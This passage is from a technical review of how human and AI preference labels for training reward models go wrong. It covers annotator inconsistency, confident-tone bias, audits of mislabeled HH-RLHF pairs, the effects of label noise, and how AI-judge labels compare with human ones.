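Personal background seems to explain only a little of the variation between annotators. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. But these and other traits accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved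 harm to children, accounted for 27%. Most of the prompts were borderline by design, and people rated requests instead of comparing answers, so the percentages may differ for preference labels.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Both explanations so far, taste and background, assume that each annotator has a preference to report. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have none. It draws on decades of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study in which Converse asked people the same political questions months apart and got answers that were close to random. Many respondents had no opinion and gave an answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later experiments found that people choose A over B but rate B higher, and that they react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

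Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types, each of which calls for a different treatment:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but has to click something. It tells a developer nothing about values and should be dropped or given little weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. It contains some information, but a different wording might produce a different choice, so the developer should improve the question.
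- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a misread answer. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values and should survive a delay or a change of wording. Only here does it make sense to ask how to combine the views of different people.

They also describe a problem that consistency tests can't detect. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can apply their own reading consistently and still disagree about which answer is more helpful.

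The researchers looked for the four types in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person had given the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, including one in which a person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 were constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four were artifacts, including one in which an annotator gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's words. The last case looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

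These examples show that extreme inconsistency happens, but not how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only cases that were already inconsistent. The classification also rests on their own reading of the content. They called unstable ratings of greetings non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference someone might hold about a greeting, so all 18 cases with such generic content predictably fell into that class.

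The paper's broader estimate for PRISM is that 136 of 683 candidate pairs of ratings, or 20%, were inconsistent. This estimate is less reliable because only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same answer. The others compared scores for different answers to nearly identical prompts, and different answers can deserve different scores.

A second test used PluriHarms to see whether wording changes people's ratings. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and in 16.7% of cases an annotator's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator rated one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and another at 0. But the two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65 across all annotators, which suggests that many people saw a real difference between them. One prompt mentioned ignoring alarms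 and the other mentioned maximizing power, so the first may well sound more reckless. On a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

### Can a consistency filter introduce bias?

According to the paper, for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. If so, their answers bias the labels in one direction as well as adding noise.

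To get this result, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each PluriHarms prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They then repeated the draw using only the more consistent half of the annotators, and the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. When they used only the less consistent half, it changed on 11 prompts. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine both filters, although the paper doesn't explain it. Removing inconsistent annotators probably changes the verdict on 11.3% of prompts.

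A more serious problem is how the filter measures consistency. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = V(theme) / V(random)

V(theme) is the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme, and V(random) is the average variance of random samples of the same size from all of that annotator's ratings. The annotator counts as consistent on the theme if V(theme)/V(random) is well below 1.

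This treats different ratings for different prompts as inconsistency, even if the prompts deserve different ratings. A theme might have five prompts that run from mild to severe. One annotator rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which gives a variance of 800. Another objects to anything on the topic and rates them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, which gives a variance of 14. If both have the same V(random), the second annotator looks far more consistent, although the first has paid more attention to what each prompt asks for. Such gradations are common in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from benign to clearly harmful, and chose the final 150 prompts from these.

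The more consistent annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. But the filter could itself create this bias, because an annotator whose ratings within a theme are all close to 100 has little room to vary. Strict annotators will therefore tend to look consistent whether or not they would repeat their ratings. In the researchers' statistical model, the ratio also varied more between themes (a variance of 0.036) than between annotators (0.008), so it may reflect the topic more than the person.

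Chance may also explain some of the reversals. Most of the prompts are borderline, so the verdict of five people could change on some of them even if the full group were cut to a random half. A comparison with random halves would show how many reversals need another explanation. The paper does not settle whether filtering produces better reward models.

### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small, direct test of consistency, in which people judged the same pair twice. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal details about the participant, and the other was written without it. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

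They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons they had first marked "much better" (34 of 46) and 58.6% of those they had first marked "slightly better" (17 of 29). With so few comparisons, the overall figure has a margin of error of about ±11 points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

Even so, a 68% repeat rate is low. Two different people agree about as often in other projects, although here each person was judging answers to their own questions. In the careful-or-coin-toss model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, annotators with a settled preference would repeat their choice with probability (1 + η²)/2, where η is the share of careful judgments. A repeat rate of 68% gives η = 0.6, so annotators would be tossing a coin on 40% of pairs, and 20% of labels would contradict the annotator's own preference.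 These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because calling a pair about equal the second time counted as a change even though the participant had not switched sides.

If the result holds in larger samples, Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy needs a qualification. Someone may have a good reason to prefer the short necklace answer today and the long one on Friday. The disagreement would still be about length, as in the taxonomy, but it would not reflect a stable difference between people.

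### Errors that most annotators share

Collecting more labels can average out annotators' inconsistent answers, but not the errors they share. Shared errors are likely wherever annotators judge by a feature that is easy to notice, like length or tone, instead of one that takes work to check, like accuracy.

A preference for longer answers can reflect either taste or error. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work found that preference labels favor longer answers overall, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Annotators make an error when they treat length as a sign of quality and stop checking what the extra sentences say.

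*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how a confident tone affects annotators' judgments, using an outside check on accuracy. The researchers first measured how much different errors lower ratings of overall quality. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5. A separate group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or stating something false. Refusals lowered the quality rating the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less.

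The crowdworkers were paying attention. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt, and they rated it below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then found other faults in it.

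In the main experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write in an authoritative and persuasive tone or a cautious and uncertain one. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. They left refusals out of the main comparison because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

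Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive texts and narrower for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be false.

Annotators share this error. The setup resembled that of the first experiment, where the crowd's verdict on each error was the most common of four judgments, so the bias seems to survive a vote. The false sudoku reply uses the same tone. The experiment's weak point is its standard of truth, because the researchers who checked the texts had also proposed the hypothesis. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

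The finding is consistent with other evidence that annotators care about accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite work on HelpSteer2 in which annotators' judgments of an answer's correctness matched their judgments of its overall quality almost perfectly. But an annotator who wants correct answers will still reward a false one that sounds correct, so telling annotators to value accuracy more would not prevent this error.

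Training on such labels could teach a model to sound confident. In Hosking and colleagues' data, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had tuned on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating. The researchers rightly call this result preliminary, since the models differed in many ways besides their use of preference labels. If the effect is real, it reinforces itself, because annotators reward confidence, the next model writes more confidently, and its mistakes become harder for annotators to see.

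### Which remedies reach which errors

Narrower instructions can reduce disagreement about what counts as a fault. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts to judge answers to questions about images. In pilot rounds, some experts marked down answers over points that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers rewrote the instructions to ask only about major errors and omissions, which they defined. The share of answers on which three experts agreed about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and a similar measure for judgments of which answer was better rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

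When three people split two to one on a yes-or-no question, one of the three possible pairs agrees. In terms comparable with the earlier figures, the increase in unanimity means that agreement between two experts rose from 74% to 83%. If their errors were independent and all answers equally hard to judge, each expert's accuracy would have risen from about 85% to 91%. But the experts were also answering an easier question, and agreement rises when people stop reporting doubtful faults, whether or not the faults are real. Yasunaga and colleagues describe the change as the result of several pilots, not a controlled comparison, so different items or practice may have contributed.

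Quan tested another way of making the question more specific. He randomly divided 200 pairs of answers to writing tasks into two groups. For the first group, three annotators only said which answer they preferred. For the second, they first scored five qualities, including readability, logic and richness of content, and then gave an overall preference. The annotators agreed more often on the second group. Scoring the same qualities probably reduces disagreements that arise because annotators focus on different things. It doesn't resolve differences in taste, and none of the five qualities was factual accuracy.

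Having annotators judge some pairs twice helps detect unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5% to 8% of each annotator's work consist of repeated pairs, with at least 20 other pairs between the two judgments. By their estimate, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. They suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who clicks at random but not to distinguish an annotator who repeats 68% of their choices from one who repeats 80%. Repeats also can't detect shared errors, because annotators who fall for a confident tone the first time will probably fall for it again.

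A cheaper option is to filter pairs by the recorded strength of each preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" choices for its tests because those had been more stable. This left 291 of the 673 pairs on which participants had stated a preference. Like dropping disputed pairs, this filter removes the close calls.

When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, developers should record the disagreement instead of removing it. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's label and had them predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such a model to find requests where the assistant should ask what the user wants. It would not help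 when annotators all prefer a false answer, because their labels look the same as when they rightly agree.

Finding errors that annotators share requires someone to check the content. Asking annotators directly about accuracy isn't enough, because tone misled Hosking's crowdworkers even when they were answering that question. He and his colleagues suggest that precise instructions, many examples and a trained group of knowledgeable annotators would partly help. For questions on mathematics and academic subjects, the experts in Multimodal RewardBench read the reasoning behind answers that had already reached the correct result, and the researchers discarded 40% of the examples because the experts found flaws in that reasoning. Checking only the final results would have missed all of these flaws. Yasunaga and colleagues offered these experts $250 an hour, about 18 times the $14 an hour that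 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* received.

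## Wrong labels in public datasets and their effect on reward models

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public helpful-harmless dataset, has 160,800 training pairs. That is too many for experts to reread, so researchers looking for wrong labels use language models to read most of them. The researchers' estimates of the error rate range from about 15% to 39%, mostly because they define errors differently.

### How an audit finds suspect labels

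An audit of preference labels usually has two steps. First, researchers use a model to predict each label and flag the pairs where the recorded choice looks unlikely. Then a second judge, often a stronger model, checks the flagged pairs for wrong labels. Flagging pairs first saves money because the judge reviews only a small part of the dataset.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, flag labels that clash with those of similar pairs. For each pair, they find the 15 others with the most similar prompts. They then measure how probable the human choice is to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with and without one of these neighbors in the prompt:

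ΔLL = log P(label | pair, neighbor) − log P(label | pair).

If a neighbor lowers the label's probability from 50% to 20%, ΔLL is −0.92. The researchers average this over the 15 neighbors, compare the result with the neighbors' own averages, and flag the pairs at both extremes. A very negative value means similar pairs point to the other answer. A very positive value is also suspicious because it mostly occurs when the model initially gave the label a low probability and the neighbors only partly made up for that.

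Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compares each flagged pair with the neighbor that contradicts it most and judges whether either label is objectively wrong. It is instructed to leave close calls unchanged. In one flagged pair, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving and adds, "I think I am finez." One answer suggests trying to drive as a test. The other advises against driving drunk and offers to call an Uber. Few people would defend the recorded label, which favors the test drive.

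*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find suspect labels. The researchers train the model on a labeled dataset, then compute the reward gap, r(chosen) − r(rejected), for every training pair. The model learns the patterns that most labels follow, so labels that break those patterns tend to get small or negative gaps. People check some of these pairs, and the researchers flip the labels with the most negative gaps without checking them. They used the method to correct labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they could also apply it to human labels.

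Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, carry out only the first step. They run Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares labels with a classifier's predictions, and report the share of flagged items as their noise estimate.

### Why the estimates differ

| Data | Study | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF test set, 450 flagged pairs and their neighbors | Song and colleagues | Gemini calls the label wrong | 191 labels |
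| Same | Song and colleagues | At least two of three models call it wrong | 118 labels |
| Same | Song and colleagues | All three models call it wrong | 38 labels |
| HH-RLHF test set, random pairs | Song and colleagues | Gemini calls the label wrong | 18.4% |
| HH-RLHF training set, random pairs | Song and colleagues | Gemini calls the label wrong | 14.9% |
| HH-RLHF, 321,600 items | Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags the item | 38.97% |
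| SHP, 355,456 items | Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags the item | 47.77% |
| HelpSteer, 28,264 items | Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags the item | 3.58% |

The 191 wrong labels are 2.2% of the 8,552 pairs in the HH-RLHF test set, but Gemini read only the flagged pairs and their neighbors. The random pairs that Song and colleagues included as a control give a better estimate of the error rate. If their rate of 18.4% holds for the whole test set, nearly 1,600 of its labels are wrong. In the training set, the audit identified 3,873 wrong labels, but a rate of 14.9% would mean about 24,000. The flagging step therefore missed most of the labels that Gemini would have rejected.

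Under the simplest assumptions, 73% agreement between annotators implies a 16% error rate, which is close to the rates for random pairs. This mildly supports both estimates, although Gemini and the annotators could still be wrong about different pairs.

The drop from 191 to 38 shows how much the result depends on the judge. Gemini found an error in 38% of the cases it read, each a flagged pair and its neighbor. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick found one in 35% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 25%. Song and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how strict each model is. If strictness were the only difference, Gemini would also have found every error Claude found, and the two would agree on about 87% of cases. But any two of the models agreed on only 60% to 68%. Judges giving random verdicts at these rates would agree on about 56%, so the average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance,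 is only about 0.2. Flagged pairs are probably harder to judge than average, so the models may agree more on the rest.

Cleanlab's figure for HH-RLHF is probably much higher because it counts labels on single answers rather than on pairs. The 321,600 items are exactly twice the number of training pairs, and Pan and colleagues train reward models on single answers, so they probably labeled each chosen answer as good and each rejected answer as bad. Those labels can look wrong even if every annotator picked the better answer. Suppose the quality of each answer is an independent random draw. In a quarter of pairs, both answers are below the median, so the chosen answer is labeled good but looks bad. In another quarter, both are above the median, so the rejected answer is labeled bad but looks good. A classifier that perfectly sorted answers into those above and below the median would therefore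 contradict 25% of the labels.

If the two answers in each pair are almost equally good, that share approaches 50%. Shen and colleagues found that HH-RLHF pairs are often very similar, which could explain much of the 39%. The 48% for SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit replies, is about what Cleanlab would report if an answer seen alone gave almost no clue to whether people preferred it.

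The low figure for HelpSteer has a similar explanation. Its annotators rated individual answers from 0 to 4, and a classifier can predict such ratings more easily from a single answer. But predictable labels can still be wrong. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, has an estimate of only 6.09%, and it would look just as clean if GPT-4 consistently overrated long answers.

In HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, a user asked for studies of road-reporting systems, and annotators gave the top score of 4 to an answer listing sources that Song and colleagues could not verify. A similar answer with unverifiable statistics got a 1. The first answer may have looked convincing because it was formatted like a real reading list.

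### When a model decides which labels are wrong

When a model and a human label disagree, these audits decide which is wrong by assuming that either people or models judge better, which makes them circular. Song and colleagues count the label as wrong when Gemini rejects it. Xu and colleagues instead trust the human labels. Their reward model, trained on GPT-4o's labels, matched the human labels on about 75% of HH-RLHF test pairs, and they treat the rest as the model's errors.

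The share of rejected labels that are actually wrong depends heavily on how accurate the model judge is assumed to be. If the judge is only as accurate as the annotators and its errors are independent of theirs, half of the labels it rejects are correct. If the errors are still independent but the annotators are right 84% of the time and the judge 95%, 78% of the rejected labels are wrong. To know which case applies, researchers need to measure the judge's accuracy without relying on the labels being audited.

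Requiring several models to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models made independent errors and were each right 84% of the time, about 96% of the labels all three reject would be wrong. But language models often make the same errors, so the real figure could be much lower.

Song and colleagues also checked whether other models' judgments matched Gemini's. Three models, two of them from the Qwen family, disagreed with 35% to 39% of the human labels in the full test set and with 73% to 83% of the labels that Gemini had rejected. But they also disagreed with 53% to 61% of the labels that Gemini had examined and cleared, so much of the increase comes from the flagging step, in which a Qwen model picked out labels that looked implausible. The researchers acknowledge that the models may agree partly because of what they have in common.

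Testing the audit on items with checkable answers would avoid the circularity. Researchers could take pairs of math solutions, label them with an answer key, and flip some of the labels. They could then count how many flipped labels the audit finds and how many correct labels it rejects. This would measure the auditor's accuracy on math, but not on questions about safety or tone.

For those questions, several experts could review a random mix of flagged and unflagged pairs without seeing the recorded label or the model's verdict. They should have the option to answer that neither response is better, and they need time to check facts, since a confident tone can mislead reviewers too. If their judgments contradicted flagged labels far more often than unflagged ones, that would be independent evidence that the audit works. Song and colleagues collected no new human judgments, so they have shown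 that several models disagree with certain labels, but not how often the models are right.

### What random flips do to a reward model

Suppose people choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and a random fraction f of the labels is then flipped. The share of labels for A becomes

p′ = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p),

which can be rearranged to

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2f)(p − ½).

As long as f is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of 50% as p. The reward model therefore still learns to rank A above B if it has enough data, but with a smaller gap between their scores. Here is what happens when A is two points better, so that people choose it 88% of the time:

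| Labels flipped | Labels for A | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 20% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.63 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Flipped labels also make it harder to tell which of two answers is better. For close pairs, the number of labels needed to tell with the same confidence grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2f)², where f is the fraction of labels flipped. Compared with no flips, it takes about 6 times as many labels at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%.

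Shen and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in four public datasets and training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Performance changed little until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy on the evaluation set. As the formula predicts, the models' probabilities moved toward 50% instead of reversing.

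The lower end of that range is worse than it sounds, because random guessing already gives 50% accuracy. The 79% figure comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. If its peak accuracy was about 69%, the accuracy Song and colleagues got with a newer model on that dataset, then its accuracy fell to about 54%. On UltraFeedback, all the models kept at least 93% of their peak accuracy.

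HH-RLHF may do worse because it was noisier to begin with. If 16% of its labels are already wrong at random, flipping another 30% makes 36% wrong:

0.16 × 0.70 + 0.84 × 0.30 = 0.364.

Shen and colleagues found that the predictions of reward models trained on HH-RLHF moved faster toward 50% than those of models trained on most of the other datasets. They suggest this is because HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with.

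If reward models tolerate random errors this well, removing a few shouldn't help much. Song and colleagues flipped or deleted 3,864 of the 160,490 usable training pairs, or 2.4%, and retrained Qwen3.5-9B. Its accuracy on the original test labels went from 68.45% to 68.96% in one run and 68.55% in another. In a second experiment, they continued training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds for each version of the data. Cleaning the data raised average accuracy on the corrected test set by only 0.15 points. It raised accuracy by 3.6 points on the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, but Gemini had also cleaned the training data.

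### Errors that follow a feature

The calculation above assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped. When errors depend on a feature the reward model can detect, such as length, the model learns the errors as if they were part of the preference.

Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs. Annotators always label those pairs correctly, but when the shorter answer is better, they choose the longer one 60% of the time. Overall, 30% of the labels are wrong. If the same number of errors were spread randomly across all pairs, a reward model with enough data would pick the better answer every time. Here, however, most labels favor the longer answer in both kinds of pair, so the model learns to always choose it, and more data would only strengthen that preference. The model picks the better answer in only 50% of pairs.

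Testing against the annotators' own labels would hide this failure, because this model would score 80%, while a model that always picks the better answer would score only 70%.

Labels with the same error rate can produce very different reward models, so Wen and colleagues compare labels from ICM, their unsupervised algorithm, with equally accurate labels whose errors are random.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues fits this account. They tried to clean GPT-4o's labels without human checks, using a reward model trained on those same labels. After five rounds, accuracy on HH-RLHF had risen only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human checks on some suspect pairs and two adjustments to the weighting and filtering of the data, it reached 87.7%. If GPT-4o's errors had been random, the reward model should have corrected many of them. The cleaning probably failed because GPT-4o makes the same mistakes on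 similar pairs, though the procedure may also have been too weak.

### How a reward model can judge better than its annotators

When labeling errors are mostly random, a reward model can be more accurate than the annotators whose labels it was trained on. An annotator who is right 84% of the time mislabels about one pair in six. The reward model learns from thousands of related pairs, so the correct majority can outweigh the mistakes. In the drunk-driving example, one annotator preferred the dangerous answer, but if annotators chose the cautious answer for most similar requests, the reward model should score the safe one higher.

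Song and colleagues observed this kind of outvoting. They trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is based on how much its probability changes during training. After almost a full pass through HH-RLHF, the model scored the recorded choice higher in 71% of a sample of clean pairs, but in only 41% of the pairs whose labels Gemini had rejected, even though it had trained on those labels.

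The flagging step could have produced this result by selecting labels that Qwen already rated as implausible. But the pattern also appeared in 245 wrong labels that Gemini had identified through random sampling, where the model's preference matched the recorded choice only 45% of the time. The rest of the human labels, together with what the model had learned in pretraining, seem to have outweighed the mistakes. The comparison still relies on Gemini to identify the wrong labels.

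Xu and colleagues tested whether labels from a reward model can train a better assistant than human labels. They built the reward model from GPT-4o's labels and human checks equal to 6% of HH-RLHF, used it to relabel the whole dataset, and trained an assistant on the new labels with DPO. This assistant beat the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained on human labels. On Reddit summaries, with human checks on 7% of the data, the win rates were 62.3% and 60.2%. The researchers attribute the improvement to the removal of noisy and biased labels.

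These differences are small, and the judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The final reward model matched the human labels on 91.8% of HH-RLHF test pairs, far above the 69% that Song and colleagues report for the original test labels. A newer or better reward model is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so Xu and colleagues probably used corrected labels or an easier selection of pairs. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about the original HH-RLHF annotators.

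Reward models aren't always more accurate than annotators. The InstructGPT reward models seem to have been slightly less accurate than a single annotator. Any reward model also needs enough similar pairs to learn from.

### Why the assistant can suffer more than the test score

Label noise can harm the trained assistant more than the reward model's accuracy suggests. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports that a 10-percentage-point increase in noise can lower an assistant's win rate by 30 points. This is compatible with the finding that reward models tolerate flipped labels, because that finding concerns the reward model's accuracy, not the assistant's win rate.

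A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher, so a model that puts the better answer ahead by 0.63 points is as accurate as one that puts it ahead by 2. Training the assistant also depends on the size of the gap, because the reward has to outweigh the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If wrong labels shrink every gap to a third and the penalty stays the same, the assistant changes less. Developers can partly make up for this by lowering the penalty.

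Wrong labels shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, so chance errors can more easily change which answer scores higher. Suppose a reward model has seen few answers in a certain style and overrates them by one point. With clean labels, an answer that is two points better still scores higher. With 30% of labels flipped, its lead shrinks to 0.63 points, and the overrated answer scores higher. A test set may contain few such answers, but reinforcement learning will lead the assistant to produce more of them.

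The same amount of added noise can also do more harm in a dataset that is already noisy. The factor (1 − 2f), where f is the fraction of labels flipped, measures how much of the original preference remains in the labels. Raising f from 0 to 10% reduces this factor by a fifth, while raising it from 30% to 40% cuts it in half.

Win rates can also exaggerate small differences in quality. If one assistant's answers are slightly but consistently better than another's, a careful judge will prefer them nearly every time.

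### Training methods that allow for noise

Developers can also change the training procedure so that suspect labels count for less. Pan and colleagues propose a method called SelectiveRM, which matches each labeled answer i with the reward model's prediction for a similar answer j. The cost of a match is

C = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ).

The first term is the squared distance between numerical representations of the two answers, so it is small when they are similar. The second is the penalty for a mismatch between the recorded label rᵢ and the prediction r̂ⱼ. An algorithm finds the set of matches with the lowest total, but it only has to match a fraction κ of the data. It leaves out the items that would add most to the total, mainly labels that contradict the predictions for similar answers. The reward model then trains on the rest, and the process repeats.

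To test the method, the researchers converted the ratings in three datasets into positive and negative labels, flipped 20% of the training labels, and left the test labels alone. SelectiveRM had a lower mean squared error than ordinary training and all the other noise-correcting methods they tried:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best alternative | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
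| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

This is a reduction of 24% on HelpSteer, 11% on UltraFeedback and 36% on PKU-SafeRLHF compared with ordinary training, though the best alternative achieved most of it. The researchers also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to tune Qwen2.5-7B for 20 steps. The share of safe responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 72.7% with ordinary training and 74.5% with SelectiveRM. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged which responses were safe.

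In these tests, the researchers added the errors themselves at fixed rates, which is the easiest kind of noise to correct. The method sets κ to one minus Cleanlab's noise estimate, so on a real dataset such as HH-RLHF it would leave out 39% of the data, although Gemini rejected only about 15% of random training labels. The method also assumes that correct labels agree with their neighbors more often than wrong ones do. If annotators consistently favored longer answers, the labels that correctly favored shorter ones would look inconsistent, and SelectiveRM would tend to discard them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that errors that imitate a consistent preference could defeat the method.

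## Preference labels from AI judges compared with human labels

Training methods that allow for noise still need human labels. Developers can instead train on labels from AI judges, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

People make three claims for AI-judge labels that are easy to run together, though each needs its own evidence:

1. The judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Testing this takes several human labels for the same pairs.
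2. A model trained on the judge's labels performs as well as one trained on human labels. Testing this takes two trained models and someone to score them.
3. The judge's labels are more often correct than human labels. Testing this takes gold labels that don't come from the annotators being compared.

### How a judge labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in full. The judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, gets a prompt with instructions, sometimes a few labeled examples, the user's request, and two answers numbered 1 and 2. The instructions tell it either just to pick the better answer or to use criteria like those human annotators get, which for summaries include coherence, accuracy and coverage. The prompt ends with "Preferred Response=".

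The researchers read the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next word and rescale them to add up to 100%, so the judge doesn't have to write out a verdict. They then swap the two answers, ask again and average the results, because judges often favor the answer in a certain position.

Suppose the judge gives the false sudoku reply, answer A, a 60% chance of being better when A comes first and a 20% chance when it comes second. The average is 40%, so B gets 60%. The reward model trains on these fractions directly, with the penalty

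−0.4 log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.6 log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

If the averaged label gives B a 60% preference, the training loss is lowest when B's score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than A's. If a judge gave 90% to whichever answer came first, averaging over both orders would give 50%, and training would pull the two scores together, so position bias would produce a weak label instead of a wrong one.

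Many AI judges write out their reasoning before they decide. Lee and colleagues had their judge explain which summary was better, then added the explanation to the prompt before reading the judge's probabilities. With short instructions, this raised agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, and detailed criteria raised it to 78.0%. Adding labeled examples helped only on harmlessness, and eight examples cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. The size of the judge mattered much more than most changes to the prompt. The large version of PaLM 2 agreed with human labels 78.0% of the time, the small version 73.8%, and the extra-small version 62.7%.

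### How often judges agree with people

Lee and colleagues compare the judge's 78% agreement with human labels to the 73% to 77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found between people on the same kind of summaries. This comparison favors the judge because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, while the human figures exclude only comparisons where someone was indifferent. People would probably also agree with each other more often on the pairs Lee and colleagues kept.

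They applied no such filter to HH-RLHF, where the AI judge's labels with the best prompts matched 69% of the human labels for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. These rates are close to the 72% agreement, without ties, between Dsouza and Kovatchev's students on pairs from the same dataset.

The relabeling experiment by Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared AI judges with people more directly. Language models working alone matched 75% of the gold labels on objective pairs and 63% on subjective ones, and people without AI tools matched more in both cases.

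The agreement claim therefore holds for some datasets and judges but not in general. Even where it holds, agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge can match human labels by making the same errors people do.

### Training on the judge's labels

Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on the same pairs, one with the original human labels and one with labels from PaLM 2 Large. They then used each reward model to train an assistant. Three human raters per item ranked the assistants' answers without ties. For the harmlessness task, raters instead marked each answer as harmful or harmless.

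Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison using GPT-4o's labels. They trained assistants with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score them.

| Study | Task and measure | Scored by | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Summaries, wins over starting model | People | 71% | 73% |
| Lee and colleagues | Helpful dialogue, wins over starting model | People | 63% | 64% |
| Lee and colleagues | Harmless dialogue, answers rated harmless | People | 88% | 76% |
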